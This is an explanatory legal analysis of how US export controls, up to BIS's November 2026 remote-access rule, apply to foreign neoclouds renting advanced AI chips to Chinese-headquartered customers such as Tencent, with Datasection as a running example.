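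Datasection's share price was already volatile before the rule appeared. It fell from ¥3,285 in August 2025 to ¥1,383 on 9 April 2026, then rose to ¥5,070 by mid-June, according to Simply Wall St. That high came before Datasection lost the partner contract, and five months before investors knew of the rule. The share price also affects the company's funding, because the warrants let their holder buy shares for a little under ¥1,270. If the market price fell below that, the holder would have no reason to use them, and Datasection would lose its main source of money while the servers were still arriving.

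## US export law on rented chips before November 2026

Until November 2026, BIS generally did not treat the remote use of chips from another country as an export of those chips. This covered, for example, an engineer at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen training a model on servers that a Japanese company owned in Osaka. BIS first took this position in 2009, in a letter about a much more modest kind of computing, and largely kept to it through four years of tightening controls on the chips themselves.

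BIS can require a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology (including technical data such as manuals and plans). The difficult question was whether renting out time on a server that had arrived lawfully counted as any of these.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 an unnamed applicant asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to "grid" computing, in which a program runs on a loose group of machines in different places. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of whatever the customer produced on the machines and transferred home.

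The letter left some duties in place. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to its customer would still be exporting them. Americans could not knowingly supply computing for missile work in certain countries, or for chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability of such use.

If BIS had let a computer leave the United States on condition that certain foreign nationals did not use it, that condition also applied when the owner rented the computer out. BIS made an exception for clouds that spread work across so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. A neocloud that rents out bare-metal servers knows which customer has which machine, so it could not rely on that exception.

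In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software that customers used on a seller's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, but accepted that there might be an export of technology.

These opinions were a narrow basis for a business worth billions of dollars. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) points out that each opinion depends on the facts of its case and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. The 2008 applicant had described customers who stored data or ran set programs, on a service whose operator could not see what they were running. A three-year contract that reserves 10,000 identifiable chips for one company differs from that service, and BIS had warned that different facts might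 bring different obligations. But BIS's reasoning still fits, because the neocloud ships nothing to the user, however many chips the user rents.

### Three tests and four cases

By the end of 2023, a lawyer had to ask where a chip was and where its owner and user had their headquarters. In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China and Macau, and in November 2023 it added a test based on the owner's headquarters. It had no general test for remote users until November 2026, although rules on weapons, military intelligence and blacklisted companies could still apply depending on who the user was.

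The table applies the tests to advanced chips as the law stood in mid-2026. The licence in question is for delivering the chips.

| Case | Chip's location | Owner's headquarters | User's headquarters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent owns chips in Shenzhen | China | China | China | Required, because of location and owner |
| Tencent owns chips in Osaka | Japan | China | China | Required, because of the owner |
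| A Japanese firm owns chips in Osaka and rents them to Tencent | Japan | Japan | China | Generally not required |
| A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore buys chips | Singapore | China, through its ultimate parent | China, through its ultimate parent | Required, because of the owner |

The two Osaka cases could involve the same chips, building and engineers and differ only in the owner, yet one needed a licence and the other generally did not. The Singapore subsidiary could likewise avoid the requirement by renting from an unrelated neocloud nearby. It could even rent chips in the United States, since the controls generally did not stop users in China from accessing chips in American data centres, according to Latham & Watkins.

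The result depended on what the parties did with the chips, whatever they called the contract. A Japanese colocation landlord that housed Tencent's own servers fell under the second case because Tencent owned the chips. If a neocloud rented its servers to Tencent for three years and then sold them to Tencent, the arrangement moved from the third case to the second on the day of the sale, and the location of Tencent's headquarters triggered the licence requirement.

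### November 2023: the owner's headquarters

Under the 2022 rules, an advanced chip for Tencent needed a licence if it was going to Shenzhen but not if it was going to Osaka. From 17 November 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required sellers to get a licence if they knew that a chip was for a Chinese-headquartered company, even in an allied country. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad, which the rule would cover.

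The second and fourth cases were now fairly clear. The third was less clear, because the rule covered chips destined "for" a Chinese-headquartered entity. If a neocloud orders 10,000 chips only after one Chinese customer has reserved them all, those chips are arguably for that customer. A note in the same rule, on chips made abroad with US technology, strengthens the argument. It applies when a Chinese-headquartered company is a party to the transaction, and it lists the "end-user" as a party. In ordinary language, a company that trains its model on a chip is the chip's end user.

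The evidence is stronger for the narrower reading, that the rule did not cover tenants. In the same document, BIS asked the public what further rules it should adopt for customers who rent computing to develop powerful AI models, and how a cloud provider could recognise them. BIS would have had little reason to ask if the neocloud already needed a licence to serve those customers. It also left the 2009 opinion in place, and its stated worry was that Chinese companies would set up their own clouds abroad.

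The meaning of "headquartered" was also open, and BIS asked for comments on it. A company can register in the Cayman Islands, list its shares in Hong Kong and keep its managers in Shenzhen, or it can move its managers to Singapore and keep most of its engineers in China. The rule gave sellers no formula for deciding where such a company is headquartered.

At the end of 2023, a lawyer for a Japanese neocloud could reasonably have approved a rental to Tencent if the neocloud really owned and controlled the machines, but should have objected to giving Tencent an option to buy them. This was true whether Tencent wanted to run a chatbot or an image generator, because the headquarters rule did not depend on what an ordinary commercial customer computed.

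### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the location test worldwide for the most powerful chips, with some exceptions. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

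The rule mainly concerned hardware, but it could have given BIS considerable influence over rentals. A neocloud that needs a licence for its own chips has to accept the licence's conditions, which can include limits on who may use the chips. Under the 2009 opinion, such conditions bind the owner even though the rental itself is not an export.

BIS also introduced its first controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The controls covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. A customer could therefore have rented chips without a licence but needed one to export the trained model to its own country. Under the 2009 reasoning, the customer would probably have been responsible for getting that licence, though a neocloud that helped transfer the files would have had a weaker defence.

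For the most powerful chips, BIS moved the 2023 headquarters requirement from its old section of the EAR to the one containing the new worldwide requirement. This move caused a year of confusion after the government decided not to enforce the new rule.

### May 2025: a rule on paper

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's obligations were due to begin, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the head of BIS told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), and was not formally repealed until November 2026.

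The published law therefore still contained a licence requirement that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) inferred that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected GAO's conclusion to have little practical effect, since GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

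Both views are defensible, because one concerns what the law required and the other concerns the chance of a penalty. A Japanese neocloud could import chips for Osaka without a licence at little risk. But it would have been wiser to tell its lenders that BIS was not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement than to promise them that the requirement did not exist.

### May 2025: training models for Chinese companies

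On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance directly relevant to rented chips. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) updated the earlier advisory opinions without withdrawing them. BIS had concluded that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other countries under a US arms embargo with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

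BIS described three situations that might require a licence:

- A seller supplies chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a Chinese-headquartered company.
- A cloud provider already has the chips and transfers them to someone who will use them for such training.
- An American person or company supports the training, for example by working on the cluster.

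The second situation is the hardest to reconcile with the 2009 opinion. If giving a new tenant access to a server counts as a change of end user, a rental can be an in-country transfer even though the server never moves. BIS did not explicitly say that such access counts, and its wording would also fit a provider that hands the physical machines to another company.

It was also unclear what a neocloud had to know before it needed a licence. BIS's introduction to its examples required knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The examples mentioned only knowledge that someone would train a model for a company with its headquarters in China or another listed country. On the first reading, a neocloud could train Tencent's shopping assistant without a licence, but on the second it could not safely train anything for Tencent without one.

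The narrower reading is better law, although some lawyers leaned towards the stricter one. *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* (Mondaq, 2025) argued that the guidance itself gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger licence requirements. On this view, a company that has read BIS's warning can no longer say it was unaware of the danger. But BIS had warned only that such access has the *potential* to help the military, and the EAR's definition of knowledge requires at least an awareness of high probability. A general warning about all Chinese customers does not make military use highly probable for each of them. Evidence about a particular customer could change the answer.

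It was less clearly the better business decision. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies that trained such models to its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. Parties on the list need a licence to receive US goods, which could be worse than a fine for a neocloud that depends on Nvidia. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the statement as a warning aimed especially at operators of foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

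The statement dealt with training and did not mention serving a finished model to users, so serving models was safer than training them. A careful lawyer could therefore still have approved a Chinese tenant in the summer of 2025, preferably with a contract that ruled out military work and recorded what the customer planned to run. An American neocloud faced more risk than a Japanese one because everything its staff did for the customer could count as support by a US person, though a Japanese company with American engineers shared some of that risk. Two months after this guidance, Datasection signed its first contract with the customer reported to be Tencent.

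### January 2026: chips for China, with conditions on remote users

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on direct sales to China. It had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it would consider them case by case. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the measure of computing power used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

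Exporters still needed a licence, and they had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders. For each product, the total computing power sent to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received. Samples from every shipment had to be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory. The policy applied only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States before going to China.

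Several conditions covered people who would use the chips remotely or get access to models trained on them. The applicant had to list any intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. It also had to describe how the buyer would check its customers and keep out military users and blacklisted companies. A buyer that rented out the chips needed BIS's agreement to send model weights trained on them to an end user not listed in the application, and it could not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on them.

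BIS now had fairly detailed rules for remote users, but they applied only to chips sold to China under this policy. A Chinese cloud company renting out H200s in Shenzhen had to disclose its Chinese tenants to the US government through the exporter, while a Japanese neocloud renting out B300s in Osaka did not have to disclose any, even though the B300 is more powerful.

Tencent could now hope for a licence to install its own H200s in Shenzhen, but BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. Tencent therefore had a better chance of approval to install the same chip in Shenzhen than in Osaka. This gave Chinese companies that wanted capacity abroad another reason to rent.

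BIS attached the conditions to a licence, so it did not need to decide whether renting was an export. Some lawmakers thought BIS had no power to regulate rentals directly, and that month the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it that power. Their view does not settle what the existing statute allowed, but it helped a neocloud's lawyer conclude that an ordinary rental in Osaka still needed no licence.

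### 31 May 2026: the headquarters rule had never lapsed

By the spring of 2026 some sellers were asking whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. In January 2025 BIS had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a section rewritten by the AI Diffusion Rule, and it later promised not to enforce that rule. The sellers argued that if this left the whole section dormant, the headquarters requirement no longer applied.

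The Bureau of Industry and Security said in guidance issued on 31 May that sellers still needed a licence for any advanced chip going to a Chinese-headquartered company, wherever that company was. The bureau had suspended only the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and the headquarters requirement dated from 2023.

The sellers' argument was understandable in 2025, but it had become weak well before the guidance. BIS's January 2026 rule expressly kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which would have been pointless if sales to them didn't need a licence. A lawyer who read that rule closely should already have advised a client not to ship to the Singapore subsidiary.

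Sellers that had shipped without a licence now had a problem. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) notes that BIS referred readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which may have signalled closer enforcement. The law firm recommends that sellers review past sales and consider disclosing any that look doubtful.

BIS said the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had, as long as their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. It did not define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out. A Japanese neocloud that had bought its own chips was presumably safe, but a Chinese-owned operator in Malaysia that had bought them without the necessary licence was in a weaker position, since the purchase was arguably inconsistent with the EAR.

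The guidance did little to settle the third case, because BIS again wrote of chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities and did not mention remote tenants. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* advised data centre operators to reread the May 2025 statement whenever they took on new clients or added capacity. That was sensible, since buying more servers for a Chinese tenant would involve a new delivery and again raise the question of what the seller knew.

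In the summer of 2026, a neocloud's lawyer could still reasonably conclude that a Japanese company needed no US licence to rent its chips to Tencent for ordinary commercial work. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the law before November in much the same way. But a contract signed that summer might run until 2029, and the law could change long before then. In March, Latham & Watkins had advised cloud companies to plan for a sudden loss of access and to write protections against new restrictions into their contracts.

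## The US remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026 a Japanese neocloud has needed a US licence to rent a large cluster to Tencent, even if it owns the chips, keeps them in Osaka and sends nothing to China. BIS requires a licence from anyone who delivers the chips, or later changes their use, if the data centre will provide enough computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is itself an export.

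The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual authorship probably doesn't affect the rule's validity, since BIS issued it under its own powers. But it may matter to companies that ask BIS what an unclear phrase means, because the officials who answer may not have drafted it.

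The official text uses "super intelligence" where BIS used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology. The new term does not limit the rule to systems that surpass human ability.

### Which transactions need a licence

The new section 744.24 of the EAR covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers servers that contain the chips, as well as related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. A server maker therefore can't avoid the rule by selling finished machines instead of chips.

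The company delivering the chips needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that serves such customers above the size threshold. BIS can infer that knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that ships 5,000 chips for a customer it knows only through a tiny intermediary would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

The knowledge requirement concerns where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved, regardless of what the customer will use it for. This resolves the doubt about military purpose left by BIS's May 2025 statement. The rule covers computing for Tencent's shopping assistant just as it would for a weapons model. It also covers both training a model and serving a finished one, because BIS wants to limit both.

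The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, provided "to or for" a restricted company. It therefore still applies if a Chinese company rents through a Tokyo intermediary and the neocloud knows who is behind it, or if the neocloud's own engineers train a model on the company's behalf. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a Chinese company buys answers from a model that someone else runs in Osaka. The company is paying indirectly for time on the chips, but it can't use them to train anything. It would help if BIS clarified this, because AI developers have far more customers for answers than neoclouds have for clusters.

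A licence can become necessary long after delivery. Suppose a neocloud bought 5,000 chips in 2025 to serve Japanese banks, and in 2027 it replaces the banks with the Chinese company Alibaba. The change of use needs a licence even though the servers haven't moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who holds the chips but had no part in the original sale, so a lender that seizes a cluster from a bankrupt neocloud would have to check the next customer too.

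The rule also removes the usual exemption for small amounts of US content. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share, usually 25 percent, of its value. Without this change, a Japanese manufacturer could have put American-made chips into a large system, shown that they were worth only a fifth of its price, and sold the system freely. The chips now remain controlled inside the finished product under section 744.24.

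Most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan, so BIS relies on another part of the EAR, the foreign direct product rule, to control them. This rule applies US export law to certain goods that companies make abroad using American technology. BIS kept the rule's worldwide version for advanced chips, so a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Osaka is subject to the new control even though it has never been in the United States.

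The control does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States. A delivery from a Texas warehouse to a Texas data centre is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which under the EAR takes place within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the restriction as one on supplies to overseas data centres, although it also writes of data centres "wherever located". On this reading, Tencent could rent 10,000 chips from a neocloud in Texas without a licence under section 744.24, but not from one in Osaka. The American neocloud would still have to consider the rules on blacklisted companies, military users and support by US persons.

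### The threshold, counted in chips

Section 744.24 applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined TPP in its 2023 chip rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. The formula therefore gives the same result as multiplying the manufacturer's published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

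TPP uses a chip's "dense" speed, which is lower than the "sparse" speed that manufacturers often advertise. The sparse speed assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100, a Hopper-generation chip, performs about 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing 12,000,000 by that gives 757.96. The table shows the same calculation for newer chips.

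| Chip | Dense speed, trillions of operations a second | TPP per chip | Fewest chips over the threshold | 10,000 chips compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 13 times |
| B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 30 times |
| B300, in eight-chip servers | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 223 | 45 times |
| GB300, in 72-chip racks | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 | 50 times |

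Datasection's planned 10,000 B300 chips in Sydney would thus be 45 times the threshold, and its 5,080 in Japan about 23 times. Both clusters would exceed the threshold under any reasonable choice of chip specification. At the B300's 8-bit speed, which is about the same as the B200's, the Sydney cluster would still be 30 times the threshold.

The B300 scores higher than the B200 because it is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for serving models. Developers still do most training at 8 or 16 bits. A customer staying just under the limit therefore gets about a third less 16-bit computing from B300s than from H100s. The older H100 is the better choice for a small Chinese company that wants to train a model without needing a licence.

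The threshold is low in commercial terms. At the example's 2 kilowatts per chip, 222 B300s need less than half a megawatt, and at the price in Datasection's Sydney contract they would cost $6.6 million a year. A cluster below the threshold can still do useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 with 2.788 million GPU-hours on a version of the H100 that has slower links between chips. A cluster of 757 such chips, just under the limit, could provide those hours in about five months.

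TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect whether a customer crosses the threshold. A customer that rents 300 B300s for one day is over it, while one that rents 200 for three years is under it, even though the second gets 730 times as much computing. The rule therefore favours customers with steady needs over those that want a short burst of training.

### Adding up customers and buildings

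The threshold applies to the computing that restricted customers can use, not to the size of the data centre. A neocloud with 100,000 chips can rent 100 B300s to a Chinese start-up without a licence under section 744.24. The rule is less clear when a neocloud has several such customers, because BIS refers in one passage to access for "an entity" and in others to service to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 150 B300s each would have 8.1 million TPP apiece but 16.2 million together. Until BIS clarifies this, a neocloud should count their computing together, because the threshold is an aggregate and the plural wording fits an aggregate better.

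Chips in "linked data centers" are also counted together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as one system, including over digital links. If a neocloud gives the same customer 150 B300s in Osaka and 150 in Sydney, and its software moves work between the two sites, the customer counts as having 300. Two sites that merely belong to the same company and have internet connections should not count as linked, but many clouds fall between these two cases.

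Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers from the rest. That could mean giving each site its own storage and scheduler for those customers. A company that does this can no longer use spare capacity in one city to cover a busy hour in another.

Because the rule counts chips by data centre, a Chinese company could legally rent more than the threshold by spreading its orders across suppliers. Renting 200 B300s from each of 50 unconnected neoclouds would give it 10,000 chips, with every supplier below the threshold. The links between those chips would be far too slow for training one large model, but the chips would work well for running models that answer users' questions. To prevent this, BIS would have to count chips by customer, and each neocloud would need to know what its customers rent from competitors.

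### The exception for recommendation systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social network plays next. It considers them less of a threat to national security than other uses. The exemption is valuable because Chinese internet companies depend on these systems to sell goods and advertising. Tencent could in principle rent 10,000 B300s in Osaka to choose advertisements, and the neocloud would not need a licence for that service.

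Chips used for a recommendation system could train a language model the next day, and a neocloud that rents out bare-metal servers usually couldn't tell. Power and memory readings may help distinguish the two, because recommendation systems tend to spend much of their time looking things up in very large tables, while training a language model keeps the arithmetic units busy. These readings are becoming less useful because developers now build some recommendation systems in much the same way as language models.

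Mixed use is likely to cause more arguments than outright deception does. If Tencent used 9,000 of its B300s for recommendations and 1,000 for a chatbot, the natural reading of the rule is that only the 1,000 count, which would still be 4.5 times over the threshold. A customer that moves chips between the two jobs every hour would be much harder to classify, and the neocloud would need a contract that reserves particular machines for the exempt work.

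### The separate licence for five countries

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips and has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold. It also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian neocloud that sells used chips to another Malaysian company may need a licence.

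Section 744.24 concerns data centres anywhere abroad that serve companies headquartered in arms-embargoed nations. Some press reports have merged the two controls or misplaced them. The summary of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts the affected data centres themselves "in arms-embargoed nations". This wrongly implies that Osaka and Sydney are unaffected, when they are among the places the rule affects most.

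The table shows how the controls combine. "Large" means 10,000 B300s.

| Owner, site and customer | End-use licence under section 744.24 | Country licence |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese neocloud in Osaka, large rental to Tencent | Required | Not required |
| Japanese neocloud in Osaka, 100 B300s to Tencent | Not required | Not required |
| Japanese neocloud in Malaysia, large rental to a Japanese bank | Not required | Required |
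| Japanese neocloud in Malaysia, large rental to Tencent | Required | Required |
| CoreWeave in Malaysia, large rental to a Japanese bank | Not required | Excluded, with reports |
| CoreWeave in Malaysia, large rental to Tencent | Required | Excluded, with reports |

The exclusion in the last two rows applies to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the reporting duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which will often be the server maker. An American neocloud will probably still need to supply much of the information.

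American companies are easier for the US government to inspect and punish, which is a fair reason to require fewer licences from them. But the exclusion also helps American neoclouds win business over local ones, an advantage that has little to do with how carefully either checks its tenants.

Firmus could benefit from the exclusion on Batam if BIS accepts that OpenAI becomes the end user of a chip by renting it. BIS may be reluctant to accept this because it would imply that a Chinese tenant was also an end user under the 2023 headquarters rule, which BIS never clearly said.

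### The deadlines

BIS published an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The 60-day comment period runs to 19 January 2027 because the sixtieth day, 18 January, is a federal holiday. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, so applying by then may not be enough. BIS says it will consider applications case by case and states no presumption of refusal, but a neocloud that applies in January may not get a decision in time. The comment period ends 29 days before the deadline, so a neocloud would be unwise to wait for BIS to raise the threshold.

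It is unclear what happens on 18 February to a neocloud without a licence. BIS warns that the firm may "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off its supply of new chips than an order to stop serving its customer. A cautious lawyer would still treat continued service as a violation, because the rest of section 744.24 requires a licence to provide such remote access.

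New services get no such period. This could matter a great deal to Datasection, whose sites in Japan and Sydney were both late. If a site was serving the customer reported to be Tencent before 19 November, Datasection has until 17 February to get a licence for it. Otherwise, Datasection needs a licence before the service begins, and suppliers that know about the customer need one before they deliver the remaining servers. Morrison Foerster mentions a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way, which ends on 19 December.

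### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after it promised not to enforce it. Lenders can now be sure that the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025 does not apply to Japan, for example. The country-based requirements now apply only to the places BIS has named.

BIS also removed the controls on model weights. A Chinese company that trains a model on a small rented cluster can therefore take the finished model back to China without the licence that the AI Diffusion Rule might have required. BIS now relies almost entirely on limiting access to chips, rather than on controlling the models trained on them.

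Two parts of the old rule survive: the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and a licence exception for companies that need such chips for manufacturing work. BIS separately tightened the checks that chip factories make on designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence, but this affects neoclouds only indirectly, as buyers of chips.

### Were earlier rentals lawful?

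BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of existing ones. It also makes several statements about the legal position of data centres that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster considers these statements significant but contestable. The data centres' legal position matters because the Export Control Reform Act allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. If 10,000 chips cost $640 million in total, Datasection's likely price, the maximum penalty would be nearly $1.3 billion.

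BIS's best argument is that chips bought specifically for one Chinese tenant already needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters rule. The argument is weaker if a neocloud bought the chips for general use and found a Chinese tenant later.

The 2009 opinion that computing capacity was not subject to the EAR counts against this. BIS also calls the control "new" and has given existing services time to apply, which would be odd if the conduct had always been illegal. US courts expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before it imposes a penalty. A neocloud that relied on published opinions would have a good defence.

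Ordinary rentals before 19 November were probably lawful. A neocloud that bought its chips specifically for a Chinese customer faces more legal risk, particularly if it let that customer's staff run the site.

Operators that received chips without a licence they needed are in a worse position. In May 2026 BIS gave permission to keep using such chips, but only "until further notice" (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). BIS could withdraw that permission at any time, so a lender should not assume it settles who may use the chips for the rest of a five-year loan.

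### Regulating a service by regulating the chip

A neocloud sells a service, but BIS has power over goods, software and technology. The new rule therefore applies to the hardware behind the service, treating a change in its end use as an in-country transfer. In BIS's view, a server in Osaka changes end use when the neocloud begins using it to provide large-scale computing to a restricted company, even though the server has not been moved or altered.

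This reading is reasonable. BIS has long controlled items according to their use. For example, moving a pump from a dairy to a weapons factory can require a licence even if the pump stays in the same country. Serving Tencent with a chip is a different use from serving a Japanese bank, at least if BIS has said in advance that the difference matters.

The objection is that the neocloud may be using the chip the same way in both cases, to run a rental business. If the tenant is not an exporter or recipient of the chip, as the 2009 opinion implied, then replacing one tenant with another changes nothing about the chip. BIS would be using its power over goods to regulate a business relationship that Congress left out of the statute. Wiley Rein takes a middle position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, arguing that the rule considerably narrows BIS's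 earlier view but does not entirely overturn it.

BIS has the better case for chips delivered after 19 November, because the recipient knows the conditions before accepting the chips and BIS is only limiting what a buyer may do with an American product. Its case is weaker for chips that a foreign neocloud bought years earlier without such conditions. Neither side is likely to get a quick ruling, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. To get a ruling, a neocloud might have to break the rule and contest the penalty, which few lenders would allow.

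### Owners that need no more chips

The threat of losing future chips works well against a growing neocloud. CoreWeave could not survive for long without Nvidia, and a company with Datasection's plans for further sites would lose a lot. The threat works less well against a foreign company that has all the chips it wants, has no American staff or assets, and intends to rent the chips out until they wear out. BIS can't enter a building in another country to switch them off, and ten thousand chips rented at $3.39 an hour each bring in almost $300 million a year.

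BIS can still make the business harder to run by putting the owner on its Entity List, which would restrict the supply of replacement parts and controlled software. The effect would be slow. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to about 6 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, even if each fault destroyed a chip, a cluster with no replacements would still have over 80 percent of its chips after three years.

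Banks and landlords may act against a blacklisted owner before its chips fail. Loan agreements usually require the borrower to comply with export law, so a blacklisting could allow lenders to demand repayment. An owner avoids this risk if it has paid off its chips or borrowed from a bank that doesn't care about US law. Chinese customers therefore have an incentive to look for such owners, and to pay in advance so that owners can borrow less.

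BIS has therefore also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new chip licence requirements. The Japanese government would presumably stop one small neocloud rather than let the whole country lose easy access to Nvidia's chips. A government has less reason to act if its country gets few of these chips anyway or depends more on trade with China.

### The Remote Access Security Act

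Congress has been considering a more direct approach. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote access here means a foreign person's use of a controlled item from a different location over a network, such as the internet or a cloud service.

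The Act would not itself forbid any rental, so BIS would still have to write rules specifying which chips and customers they cover. It could reuse much of section 744.24. BIS could then require a licence for the service itself and would no longer need to show that a chip's use or user had changed. This would answer the main legal objection to the present rule, at least for access that begins after the new rules take effect.

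The Act could also close the gap for data centres in the United States. A Chinese engineer in Shenzhen who uses a chip in Texas is a foreign person with remote access to a controlled item, whether or not the chip crossed a border. BIS could then apply the same threshold in Texas as in Osaka. American neoclouds would lose a possible advantage, though most have plenty of other customers.

The definition of cloud services in the Senate's text could affect which neocloud contracts the law covers. The US government's standard definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes customers who draw on a shared pool of computing on demand and can quickly change how much they use. A start-up that rents eight chips for a weekend fits this definition well, but a company that reserves 10,000 bare-metal servers for three years, with no other tenant on them, hardly fits it. A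 law limited to cloud services as defined this way could therefore miss the largest contracts. The House's broader phrase, access through a network connection, avoids this problem, and the Senate would do well to keep it.

The Senate is not known to have voted on the Act, which had apparently not become law by early December 2026. Its most likely route into law is the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 5 December Senator Jim Banks said that the Senate version contained his own AI OVERWATCH Act and export-control measures from Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He did not name the other senators' measures,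 so it is unclear whether they include the Remote Access Security Act.

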